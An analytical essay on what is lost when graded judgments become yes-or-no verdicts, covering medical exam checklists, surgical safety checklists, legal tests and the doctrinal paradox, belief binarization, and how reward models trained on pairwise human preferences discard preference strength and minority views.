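Observers agreed about equally well with either form, which goes against the older view that checklists only look objective. The ratings were more consistent between items and between stations, but this is not clearly an advantage. Washing hands and asking about allergies are separate habits, so a student who does one may not do the other, while an observer who likes a student may give high marks on every scale. Nearly all the studies with several stations also used the same rating form at each one, whereas the checklist changed with the task. The figure of 0.66 is especially uncertain because it comes from only four studies, and Sherbino, in *#KeyLIMEPodcast 86*, gives its 95% interval as 0 to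 0.84.

Ilgen and colleagues found that checklists and ratings usually separated levels of training about equally well, and that when one did better, it was usually the rating. Wood and Pugh later found something similar, but with different tasks. The review by Ilgen and colleagues left out studies with simulated patients, and most of its tasks were technical ones such as surgery, endoscopy and resuscitation. The right questions in an interview depend more on what the patient has just said than the right steps in stitching a wound do. The review therefore provides little evidence about cases like the headache, where a checklist is most likely to miss something.

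The correlation of 0.76 is high, given that two observers using the same kind of form agree at only about 0.8. But in 39 of the 45 studies, the same person filled in both forms, so one score could easily have influenced the other. Mahmoud found an even higher correlation, 0.86, among 71 students in Riyadh, again with one examiner completing both forms.

A high correlation between total scores can also hide disagreement about particular performances. Ibrahim, McCall and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement and reliability of global rating versus checklist scores*, studied the final exam of 36 medical students in Rwanda. At each of 15 stations, an examiner completed a 20-mark checklist and then gave a global rating of fail, borderline or pass. The students' overall results on the two measures had a correlation of 0.92, but the correlation at individual stations ranged from 0.28 to 0.87, excluding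 two stations where every student got the top rating.

Every student passed the exam overall on both measures. Ibrahim and colleagues report that no student failed any station on the checklist, but six of the examiners' 540 global ratings were fails. They conclude that global ratings can reveal weak performances that checklists miss. This is plausible, since a student could complete most of the steps and still do something dangerous that isn't on the form. But nobody checked the six fails independently, so some could have been harsh or mistaken.

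The report of no checklist failures is also hard to reconcile with the study's other figures. At one station, the average checklist score was 73.3%, with a standard deviation of 10.7 points, and the pass mark was 64.4%. If the scores followed a bell curve, about seven of the 36 students would have scored below the pass mark. The real scores may have had an unusual distribution, but the contrast between six failures and none needs checking before other schools rely on it. Since all the students were in their final year, the study can't show whether either score rises with training.

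### What checklists do well

Observers can use a checklist with little preparation. In *Probing the effect of OSCE checklist length on inter-observer reliability*, Hurley, Giffin and colleagues (2015) asked 57 emergency doctors without special training to use yes-or-no checklists to mark four videos of a student. A panel had watched the recordings repeatedly and agreed on the correct marks. The doctors matched the panel on 86% of the criteria, and lengthening the list from 20 to 40 criteria made no significant difference. However, accuracy was only about 73% at a station about vertigo, and Hurley and colleagues suggest that anything below 90% to 95% would probably be unacceptable in an important exam.

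These observers were doctors, who already knew what a competent examination looks like. Simulated patients can also fill in checklists, but how well they do it seems to depend on the criteria. *The Agreement of Checklist Recordings Between Faculties and Standardized Patients* (2003) compared their marks with those of medical teachers. The two groups agreed on 82% of the marks at a station about chest pain and 71% at one about breaking bad news. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the figures were 0.49 and 0.19. It is presumably easier to agree on whether a student asked where the pain was than on whether the student broke the news gently.

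Checklists also give more specific feedback. A student who gets a global rating of 2 out of 5 knows that something went wrong, but can see what to do next time from an empty box beside "asks about allergies". Checklists can help examiners notice omissions they might overlook in an otherwise charming consultation. Mahmoud adds that a broad rating is harder to defend if a student challenges the result.

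An examiner can keep these advantages without scoring every criterion yes or no. Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020), in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, describe an exam that gives full credit for measuring blood pressure to within 5%, partial credit for within 10% and none otherwise. The exam also groups related steps into broader items that examiners rate at three levels. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* reports a study of 45 physicians performing heart scans, in which a checklist with five-point scales and a global rating both separated levels of expertise. The paper suggests that the five-point scales may explain why this checklist did better than the yes-or-no checklists in earlier studies.

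Graded criteria recover some of the differences in degree that yes-or-no items lose, but they don't record the order of events or the reasons for them. An examiner has to judge the consultation as a whole to assess those. Newble recommends using both methods, with checklists for specific things that every student must do and global ratings for communication and for problems that a doctor can solve in several ways. Even a good checklist still needs a rule for combining its items into a score.

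### Checklists that prompt a surgical team

Some medical checklists are meant to prevent oversights rather than grade a performance. Before an operation, a team may read through a surgical safety checklist so that nobody forgets to confirm the patient's identity, the site of the operation and any allergies. The completed form is little evidence of the surgeon's skill, but that doesn't matter because nobody is using it to compare surgeons. The checklist should be judged by whether fewer patients come to harm.

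The first large study, *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009), compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%. These results looked very promising, but the study had no control group, so other changes in the hospitals could have contributed to the improvement.

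A randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals dealt with much of that problem by introducing the checklist to different surgical departments at different times. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) found that complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that could have been due to chance.

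The results were much weaker when a whole health system adopted the checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital began using the checklist. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither difference was statistically significant.

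One possible reason is that the hospitals in the smaller studies put more effort into training their teams. A checklist can prompt a surgeon, an anaesthetist and a nurse to stop and discuss a patient's allergies, but a busy team can tick the box without having the discussion, and the hospital's records will look the same.

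## What happens to trade-offs when several criteria are combined

Unlike a surgical team using a safety checklist, an institution that uses a checklist to make a decision needs a rule for combining the ticks into one result. It can add them up, require all of them, or require a minimum number.

The table applies these rules to an invented inspection of three restaurant kitchens. The inspector records the temperatures in brackets but reports only whether each kitchen met each criterion.

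| Criterion | Kitchen A | Kitchen B | Kitchen C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooks chicken to at least 75°C | not met (50°C) | met (82°C) | met (75°C) |
| Keeps the fridge at 5°C or below | met (5°C) | met (2°C) | met (5°C) |
| Has hand-washing water of at least 40°C | met (40°C) | not met (39°C) | met (40°C) |
| Labels the shelves | met | met | met |
| Displays its certificate | met | met | met |
| Add them up | 4 | 4 | 5 |
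| Require all five | fail | fail | pass |
| Require any four | pass | pass | pass |

Kitchen A's chicken could put somebody in hospital. Kitchen B is probably the safest of the three, but its tap water is one degree too cool. A and B get the same result under every rule. If we add up the ticks, A's labels and certificate help to make up for its undercooked chicken. If we require all five ticks, B fails because of its tap water.

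None of these rules can separate A from B, because each applies a cutoff to the total number of ticks, and A and B have the same total. Requiring all five criteria sets the cutoff at 5, and requiring any four sets it at 4. Five yes-or-no criteria can produce 32 patterns of ticks but only six totals, from 0 to 5.

Weights solve part of the problem. If the chicken counts for ten points and everything else for one, A scores 4 out of 14 and B scores 13. But C still beats B with 14, although most inspectors would accept slightly cooler tap water in exchange for a much colder fridge. No set of positive weights can put B ahead, because C has every tick that B has and one more. B fails the water criterion by one degree and gets no credit for the three extra degrees of cooling in its fridge.

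A score based on the temperatures could represent this exchange. If each degree of tap water is worth a points and each degree of fridge cooling is worth b points, B loses a points and gains 3b, so the exchange is worthwhile when 3b is greater than a. The inspector still has to choose a and b, but the score makes that choice possible.

### Five symptoms out of nine

For a diagnosis of major depression, the American Psychiatric Association's manual, DSM-5, requires at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks. One of the five must be low mood or loss of interest. The other seven symptoms on the list include poor sleep, tiredness, feelings of worthlessness and thoughts of death. The symptoms must also cause significant distress or impairment, and the doctor has to rule out certain other explanations.

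A diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest. Of the 256 ways to have five or more symptoms, 29 include neither of those two, so 227 qualify. Two patients with the same diagnosis may share only one symptom. This flexibility is useful because a rule that required all nine symptoms would surely exclude most people who need treatment.

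But the severity of one symptom can't make up for the absence of another. Suppose one patient has severe low mood, no interest in anything, overwhelming guilt and daily thoughts of suicide. With only four symptoms, this patient doesn't qualify, while a patient with five moderate symptoms does. On the 0-to-3 scale that parents used in the study by Lahey and colleagues, the first patient might score 12 and the second 10.

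DSM-5 has a separate category for depressive episodes with too few symptoms for major depression, so the first patient could still get a diagnosis, and a good doctor would treat them urgently either way. But a researcher who recruits only people with major depression would turn this patient away.

### Binary and scalar tests in law

Lawmakers also choose between lists of conditions and tests that allow trade-offs. *Rules, Standards, and Such* (Clermont, 2020) divides legal directives into binary and scalar ones. A binary directive is a checklist of one or more yes-or-no conditions. Under a scalar directive, the judge considers factors that come in degrees, usually in relation to one another.

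Clermont classifies a speed limit of 70 miles per hour as binary and a ban on unreasonable speeds as scalar. New York uses both; it sets numerical limits and also bans driving faster than is "reasonable and prudent."

Clermont's main example is the preliminary injunction, a court order that can stop somebody from acting until the case is decided. Judges consider whether the person asking for it is likely to win, whether that person would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, how that harm compares with the harm to the other side, and what the public interest requires. Courts have sometimes treated these as four separate conditions and sometimes as factors on a sliding scale.

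The choice can decide a case. Suppose a woman claims to own a house that a developer plans to demolish on Monday, and the judge thinks there is a 40% chance that she is right. If she is right and the demolition goes ahead, she loses a $500,000 house. If she is wrong and the court delays the demolition, the developer loses $10,000.

expected cost of refusing the order = 0.4 × $500,000 = $200,000

expected cost of granting it = 0.6 × $10,000 = $6,000

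A court that requires a better than even chance of winning would refuse the order and let the demolition go ahead. Clermont favours comparing the two expected costs, a test that would stop the demolition. The comparison works because everything in the example has a price. Clermont accepts that a true balancing test needs considerations that a judge can measure and compare, and that binary directives are usually easier to apply consistently.

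Judges sometimes bring trade-offs back into a test that leaves them out. The official test for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that a court may issue without a hearing, is immediate and irreparable harm. Clermont says judges in practice are likely to consider the strength of the case and the harm to others as well, so the test resembles the one for a preliminary injunction.

### Three judges and two conditions

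A new problem appears when several people answer the same yes-or-no questions. Suppose a defendant is liable only if a valid contract existed and the defendant did something it forbade. Three judges agree about the law but disagree about the facts.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant do what it forbade? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
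| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majorities contradict each other. If the court votes on the two conditions and applies the law to the results, the defendant has to pay. If it votes directly on liability, the defendant doesn't have to pay, even though a majority finds each condition met. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this problem, known as the doctrinal paradox.

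The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that replacing majority voting with another procedure would not solve the problem in general. They considered procedures that accept any consistent opinions, give every member equal influence, and settle each question in the same way, using only the members' answers to that question. No such procedure always gives the group a complete and consistent set of answers.

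If each judge were equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of views about the two conditions, independently of the other judges, the paradox would arise in 6 of 64 possible cases, or about 9%. Real judges hear the same evidence and often agree, so this figure is only an illustration. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) is a mathematical study of how likely the paradox is.

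The contradiction disappears if the judges report probabilities instead of verdicts. Suppose Judge 1 is 90% sure of each condition, Judge 2 is 90% sure of the contract and 30% sure of the forbidden act, and Judge 3 is 30% sure of the contract and 90% sure of the forbidden act. If each judge treats the two questions as independent, they put the chance of liability at 81%, 27% and 27%. The averages are 70% for each condition and 45% for liability. These averages are consistent, because two conditions can each be 70% likely while the chance that both hold is 45%.

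Averaging removes the disagreement between the judges, but a cutoff of 0.5 brings back the contradiction, because the court then answers yes to each condition and no to liability.

### Two elements at 60%

The same difficulty can arise with a single juror. In most civil cases the plaintiff must prove every element of the claim to be more likely than not. Suppose there are two elements, each with a probability of 0.6, and they are independent:

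probability that both are true = 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

If the juror checks the elements one at a time, both pass and the plaintiff wins, even though there is a 64% chance that at least one element is false. In 100 such cases, about 64 defendants would have to pay when they shouldn't. This is the conjunction problem, which the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made well known in the 1970s.

The juror could apply the cutoff to the whole claim instead, which follows from the formula for the costs of error if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. Two equally probable, independent elements would then each need a probability above 0.71, and five would each need 0.87. This makes long claims harder to prove, but only because they have more ways to be false. If the juror checks elements separately, a plaintiff who would lose on a single element with a probability of 0.36 could win just because the lawmaker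 divided it into two independent parts, each with a probability of 0.6.

The size of the problem depends heavily on whether the elements are independent. If two elements each have a probability of 0.6, the probability of both can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. When a single witness supports both, a juror who believes the witness about one will probably believe the other, so the problem is smaller in cases that depend on a single piece of evidence. It disappears only if one element practically guarantees the other.

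Another response is to change the arithmetic by using multivalent logic, in which a statement can be partly true. Clermont has applied this logic to combining evidence. One common rule gives "A and B" the value of whichever part is less true, so a claim with two elements at 0.6 would itself have a value of 0.6.

This rule makes sense for attributes that come in degrees. If a soup is fairly hot and fairly spicy, it seems right to call it fairly hot and spicy, without multiplying anything. The rule doesn't work for uncertainty about facts, such as whether somebody signed a contract or whether it will rain. If there is a 60% chance of rain on Saturday and an independent 60% chance on Sunday, the chance of rain on both days is 36%.

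### Turning all of one's beliefs into yes or no

No cutoff short of certainty fixes this. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. If we say yes to anything more than 99% likely, we must say that each ticket will lose, and also that one of them will win. A cutoff of 99.99% avoids the contradiction in this lottery, but not in one with a million tickets. Requiring certainty avoids it in every lottery, but courts could then almost never find against anybody.

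*Aggregating Probabilistic Judgments* (2019) gives the usual name for this problem, belief-binarization. Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved a general result about it in 2018. They considered rules that turn a person's degrees of belief into yes-or-no beliefs, and set four conditions:

- The rule works for any consistent set of probabilities.
- It gives a yes or a no to every proposition, without contradictions.
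- Its answer about each proposition depends only on the probability of that proposition.
- If the person is already certain about everything, it changes nothing.

No rule can meet all four conditions unless the propositions have too few logical connections for a conflict to arise. The conditions look modest, and most people who use a cutoff probably assume they can meet all of them.

The proof relies on a similarity between probabilities and votes. In the table of judges, two thirds accept each condition and one third accepts both. A single juror who thought the three judges' accounts equally likely would assign these same fractions as probabilities. Dietrich and List could therefore derive their result from a theorem about groups. *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs* (2023) studies related impossibility results for groups that must form shared yes-or-no beliefs from their members' probabilities.

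The third condition seems the easiest to give up, because a juror can look at the probability of the whole claim before deciding what to say about its parts. In later work, Dietrich and List allowed the same probabilities to lead to more than one acceptable set of beliefs, and found that this didn't help as long as each proposition was still judged separately. This gives courts and people who use checklists a good reason to keep the probabilities until the last step, since nobody can recover the probability of the whole from yes-or-no verdicts on its parts.

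### What makes a crowd

All these examples assume that the original judgment had a definite degree to lose. The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott argues that many ordinary words have no single underlying scale. Katz and Sandroni (2021), in *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality*, use this argument to explain why courts insist on yes-or-no verdicts.

Endicott compares 1,000 people scattered around Hyde Park with six angry people shouting outside a government building. Both are borderline cases of a crowd. When one more person joins the six, the seven are more of a crowd than the six were. If the six had been exactly as much of a crowd as the people in the park, the seven would have to be more of a crowd than the people in the park. But one extra person doesn't seem enough to make that true. So the first two groups weren't equal, and neither was more of a crowd than the other. Whether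 a group is a crowd depends on both number and density, and the meaning of "crowd" doesn't fix how much of one makes up for a lack of the other.

We could invent an index. Hyde Park covers about 1.4 million square metres, so the density of people there is about 0.0007 per square metre. Suppose the protesters stand one to a square metre.

| | Number × density | Number² × density |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people in the park | 0.7 | 714 |
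| Six protesters | 6 | 36 |
| Seven protesters | 7 | 49 |

The protesters rank far ahead of the park on the first index and far behind it on the second, and neither index is obviously the right measure of a crowd.

Katz and Sandroni find the same difficulty in negligence. Suppose one company risks $100,000 of expected harm to save $90,000, and another risks $30,000 to save $1,000. The first risks more harm, but the second has the larger gap between harm and savings ($29,000 against $10,000). It isn't clear which is more negligent, so a judge can't simply make damages proportional to negligence.

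They also borrow an example from the philosopher Larry Temkin about 1,000 people who are each either very well off or badly off. Inequality might seem worst when only one person is badly off, because that person is singled out. It might instead seem to grow with the number of people who have a complaint, or to peak when the population is evenly divided. One could even say it stays the same throughout, if what matters is that the society tolerates such a gap at all.

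The strongest reason to doubt that a verdict always discards a degree is that the judge may not have a precise degree in mind. An examiner who hesitates over a warm but careless student, for example, may not have settled on an exact overall mark. Forcing the examiner to give 62 out of 100 would then create precision that wasn't there, so a yes-or-no verdict would not have discarded a mark of 62.

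But Katz and Sandroni go too far when they conclude that borderline cases have no order a graded rule could use. Both indices put the seven protesters ahead of the six, as any sensible index would. The example shows that the ranking is incomplete, but we can still compare many pairs. A driver who goes faster than another, in worse weather and for a weaker reason, is more negligent however we weigh these factors. If the law treats both drivers as "negligent", it loses this difference.

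A yes-or-no line doesn't avoid the difficulty either. If the police treat the six protesters as a crowd but not the people in the park, they have ranked the two groups in practice. They have also decided how much density makes up for low numbers, even if nobody wrote that trade-off down. A verdict commits them to less than a full index would, because they have to settle the trade-off only at the line between crowds and other groups. This is an advantage, but a smaller one than Katz and Sandroni suggest.

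### Kolber's reply and a percentage of fault

Katz had made a version of this case before, claiming that attempts to make the law less all-or-nothing were doomed. Kolber, who argues for smoother laws, replied in a chapter published in 2016 that such changes are possible and often desirable, although their drawbacks have to be weighed against their benefits. The chapter appeared five years before Katz and Sandroni's article, so it isn't a direct reply to their use of Endicott.

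Kolber's argument is most convincing when the law depends on one measurement. Kolber suggests adding one day in prison for every foot inside the boundary, instead of a fixed penalty for selling drugs within 1,000 feet of a school. A dealer beside the school would get nearly three extra years, and one at 990 feet would get ten extra days. Endicott's argument doesn't apply here because any two distances can be ranked, though courts would have to measure the distance more carefully. Endicott's argument also has little force against probabilities of guilt, which lie on a single scale from 0 to 1, even if jurors find it hard to place their estimates on it.

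Recklessness is harder to place on a single scale. Kolber notes that it may have several dimensions, such as how much risk a person took and how unjustified the risk was, and suggests that each may lie on its own spectrum. That is true, but a prison sentence needs one length, so someone still has to combine the dimensions.

Courts already use graded judgments of fault in accident cases. Many American states used to refuse compensation to anyone whose carelessness had contributed even slightly to the accident. Most now use some form of comparative negligence, in which the court reduces the payment by the injured person's share of the fault. If the damage is $100,000 and the injured person was 20% at fault, a pure version of this rule awards $80,000, where the old rule awarded nothing.

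Katz and Sandroni could fairly ask where the 20% comes from, since fault depends on speed, attention, visibility and other factors. Equally reasonable jurors might say anything from 10% to 30%. The award would then be between $70,000 and $90,000, and any two awards in that range are closer to each other than either is to zero. A rough scale can therefore be better than a yes or a no even if no exact figure is correct. If reasonable answers ran from 5% to 95%, the percentage would be little more than a guess, and Katz and Sandroni would have the better argument.

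When the criteria conflict that much, it may be best to record them separately. A police report can give the number of people in the park and how widely they were scattered, rather than rating them as 40% of a crowd. A judge who later has to give a yes-or-no verdict will then know more than if the report had said only "crowd".

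## What reward models lose when people only say which answer is better

People who compare two AI answers may care about several qualities, such as accuracy and tone, but they usually report only which answer they prefer. Most reward models turn these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If d is the reward of answer A minus the reward of answer B, then

chance that a person prefers A = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

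The logistic function σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the two rewards are the same. If A's reward is higher by 0.2, A has a 55% chance of winning the comparison, and if it is higher by 2, A has an 88% chance. But if one person compares each pair once, the most likely record in both cases is "A wins".

Developers fit the reward model by minimising a loss, a number that is large when the model gives a low probability to the choices people made. For one comparison, with d now meaning the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's,

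Bradley–Terry loss = −log σ(d)

If d is A's reward minus B's, the loss for an "A wins" verdict is log(1 + e^(−d)). This is 0.69 when d is 0 and 0.13 when d is 2, and it keeps falling as d grows. Training on a single "A wins" verdict therefore always raises A's reward relative to B's, even if the person barely preferred A.

Other comparisons can keep the model from exaggerating a small difference. If people compare 100 similar pairs, each with a true difference of 0.2, about 45 of the labels will favour the worse answer, and a model that gives similar answers similar rewards will learn a small gap. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that standard training relies entirely on this kind of generalisation to learn how strong a preference is.

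If many people compare the same pair, we can calculate the difference directly from the share p who choose A:

d = log(p / (1 − p))

A vote of 55 to 45 gives 0.2, and a vote of 88 to 12 gives 2. But Whitfill and Slocum (2025) note in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that real datasets typically contain only one comparison of any two answers. They also argue that agreement is a poor measure of importance. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the formula would treat the two improvements as equally large.

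### Taking a majority vote before training

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that when several people compare the same pair, developers usually keep only the majority's choice. Suppose panels of five vote on each pair. If 55% of people prefer A, a panel's majority will choose A about 59% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.38 instead of 0.2. If 88% prefer A, the majority will choose it almost 99% of the time, and the difference grows from 2 to 4.2. With panels of 1,001 people, A would win nearly every vote in both cases, and the results would not distinguish a slight preference from a strong one.

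Some developers also discard the close cases. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked three to five people to compare each pair of answers on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better". They averaged the three most similar labels and rounded the result. If two people slightly preferred A and one slightly preferred B, the average rounded to zero and they left the pair out of training, a rule that removed 22% of the pairs. Wang and colleagues worried that these pairs would add noise, but these pairs are also the best evidence that two answers are about equally good.

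*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for training on the whole distribution of votes instead of a single verdict. This keeps the evidence of disagreement, but a reward model may still not learn much from it. *Diverging Preferences* found that reward models predicted similar gaps in reward between two answers whether people agreed or disagreed about which was better, even after training on every annotator's label.

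### Four ways to use the strength of a preference

Developers can also ask people how much better the preferred answer is. Even then, the most common practice is to keep only which answer the person preferred, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The alternatives mostly change the reward model's loss function.

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) subtracts a margin m, which is larger for stronger preferences:

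margin loss = −log σ(d − m)

One version set the margin m to 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". When the reward gap is 2, the loss is 0.13 without a margin and 1.31 with a margin of 3, so training with the margin keeps widening the gap. Meta found that the margin helped most on pairs where one answer was clearly better. It also pushed the rewards toward two separate clusters, even though it was meant to preserve degrees of preference. Meta dropped the margin from Llama 3 because the improvements had diminished.

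HelpSteer2's scaled loss multiplies the plain loss by the strength of the preference:

scaled loss = −m × log σ(d)

When m is 3 for "much better" and 1 for "slightly better", one "much better" judgment counts as much as three "slightly better" ones. Wang and colleagues compare this to showing the model the same pair several times.

Soft labels replace "A wins" with a probability q that A is better:

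soft-label loss = −q × log σ(d) − (1 − q) × log σ(−d)

Developers can take q from the share of people who chose A, as *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes, or assign a value to each label, such as 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.95 for "significantly better". *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) states the assumption behind this, that the labels should on average equal the true chance that people prefer A. On that assumption, 0.75 is right for "slightly better" only if about three quarters of people would choose the same answer.

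In all three methods, somebody has to choose the numbers. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, propose learning them from the data with ordinal regression, which is essentially Pearson's model with several cutoffs. The hidden score is the reward difference, and each label covers the range between two neighbouring cutoffs:

ordinal loss = −log [σ(upper cutoff − d) − σ(lower cutoff − d)]

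Suppose "slightly better" covers reward differences (d) from 0.5 to 1.5. The loss for that label is lowest when d is 1, so training raises a d of 0.2 and lowers a d of 4. Soft labels can also lower d, since a q of 0.75 pulls it toward 1.1. The margin and scaled losses always fall as d grows, so with them only conflicting labels or some other limit on the model can keep a slight preference from becoming a large reward difference.

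Training adjusts the reward model and the cutoffs together. If the model can place every label in the right range, multiplying all the rewards and cutoffs by the same number larger than 1 always lowers the loss. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore add a penalty on large cutoffs.

### How much the new losses help

RewardBench is a common test of reward models. It contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and measures how often the reward model scores the better one higher. Wang and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model scored 91.5 with the plain loss, 91.5 with the margin and 92.7 with scaling.

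Afsharrad and colleagues used three smaller models and two datasets. The table gives average RewardBench scores, with the best of the four in bold. The ordinal column shows their most successful version, which uses the same cutoffs whichever answer is better.

| Model and training data | Margin | Scaled | Soft labels | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | **84.3** |
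| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 74.9 | **80.0** | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer2 | 76.8 | 78.1 | **80.7** | 76.8 |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | **80.7** |
| Mistral, HelpSteer3 | 72.7 | **75.6** | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer3 | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | **76.4** |
| Average | 75.4 | 76.8 | 73.8 | **78.5** |

The ordinal loss has the best average, but it scores highest in only three of the six comparisons, one of them by 0.2 points. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, it scores highest of the four losses in four of six comparisons, by 0.3 to 1.7 points. The gains are small, and the order of the other methods changes so much from row to row that some of the differences may be due to chance.

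The advantage over the plain loss looks larger. With Llama and HelpSteer2, Afsharrad and colleagues counted 433 errors on RewardBench after plain Bradley–Terry training and 282 after training with the ordinal loss, 35% fewer. When the reward model preferred the worse answer, the average gap between the two rewards fell from 3.83 to 0.50. This would be valuable in training, since one confident mistake can strongly affect what a policy learns. But the penalty on large cutoffs may also shrink all the rewards, so part of the fall could be a change of scale.

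RewardBench only records which answer scored higher, so it can't show whether the gaps between scores are the right size. Afsharrad and colleagues also tested whether the model could predict how strong a preference people had reported, from "much worse" to "much better", on 448 new pairs. It chose the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. The reward models trained with the other losses, whose cutoffs were fitted after training, reached at most 16.1% and 48.7%.

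In HelpSteer2 as a whole, about 22% of pairs have an average label of zero and another 33% are one level away. Always answering "about the same" would therefore be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one level about 55% of the time. The ordinal model does somewhat better than this baseline, and the other models do worse.

### When people want different things

So far we have assumed that everyone judges the answers by the same underlying rewards, with some random error. Suppose instead that 60% of people slightly prefer A, 40% strongly prefer B, and everyone always picks the answer they prefer. Because A wins 60% of the votes, a reward model trained with the plain loss gives A a reward 0.41 higher than B. But if a slight preference is worth 1 unit and a strong one 3, choosing A gives people 0.6 units less on average than choosing B (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6).

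Asking the same people again would not help, because they would give the same answers. The 60% figure measures only how the group is divided. The votes would be identical if the majority felt strongly and the minority didn't.

Graded labels do contain this information, but whether the reward model uses it depends on the loss. The table shows the reward difference that minimises each loss for the example's values of m and q.

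| Loss | Reward of A minus reward of B |
|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | +0.41 |
| Margin | +0.40 |
| Scaled | −0.69 |
| Soft labels | −0.12 |
| Ordinal, cutoffs at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 | −0.51 |
| Ordinal, cutoffs at 2, 4 and 6 | +1.07 |

The margin hardly changes the result because it increases both groups' influence by nearly the same amount. Scaling and soft labels both put B ahead. The ordinal loss can put either answer ahead, depending on the cutoffs learned from the rest of the data. These losses were designed to represent the strength of a preference, not to settle a conflict between groups.

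*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who made the comparison or what instructions they followed. In the paper's example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly wealthy students. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This slightly improves the answers for the majority but seriously harms the students who need the money.

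Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with hidden context, plain Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often it beats the others on average. They also prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking of answers by average benefit, even with unlimited data. Because people can sometimes get a better result under Borda count by misreporting their preferences, annotators may have a reason to lie.

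Pooling still produces the right ranking if the hidden differences affect every answer in the same random way. The ranking can go wrong when one answer matters enormously to a few people and most answers don't.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of possible rewards for each answer. They tested this on data in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer on 25.1% of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. Judging each answer by the low end of its predicted range reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. When answers were judged by the middle of the range instead, the model preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time. The improvement therefore came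 from being cautious where the annotators' aims conflicted.

Hidden context can also cause problems when only one person's preferences matter. Whitfill and Slocum describe a developer choosing between a model that corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt and a model that improves the style of the answers to two other prompts. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the developer would much rather have the first. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can reliably find the developer's preferred model from such comparisons, because two developers could choose the same answer in every pair and still disagree about which prompt matters most.

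### How much worse the trained policy can be

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the damage from pooling with a quantity called distortion. It is the worst-case ratio of the average benefit people would get from the best available policy to the average benefit they get from the trained one. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost.

The result allows for random error in people's choices. This makes the problem easier because people who care more choose more consistently, so consistency gives some evidence of how strong their preferences are. Benefits run from 0 to 1, and β describes how consistently people choose. When β is 5, someone who gets the full benefit from one answer and none from the other picks the better answer 99% of the time.

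Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about half of β. At β = 5, the best policy could therefore be about 2.5 times as good as the one training finds, however many people take part.

Their proof uses a minority who care a great deal about one special answer and a majority who are nearly indifferent. For β = 5, suppose that 20% of people get a benefit of 1 from the special answer and nothing from any other. The remaining 80% get nothing from the special answer and 0.1 from any other. The special answer is worth 0.2 on average and each of the others 0.08. But when people compare it with any other answer, the minority choose it 99% of the time and the majority 38%, so overall it is chosen almost exactly 50% of the time. Every other comparison is also a tie, so the data don't show which answer is special.

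The minority care ten times as much as the majority, but the rate at which they choose their preferred answer is only about four times as far from 50% as the majority's. A person can't choose an answer more than 100% of the time, so votes understate strong preferences.

This limit applies to every method, but some do worse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy with a reward model built from human judgments, has a distortion of at least about β when β is large, roughly twice the minimum. When developers keep the policy close to the original model, as they normally do, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other allowed policy would beat in a vote, achieves the minimum with or without this constraint.

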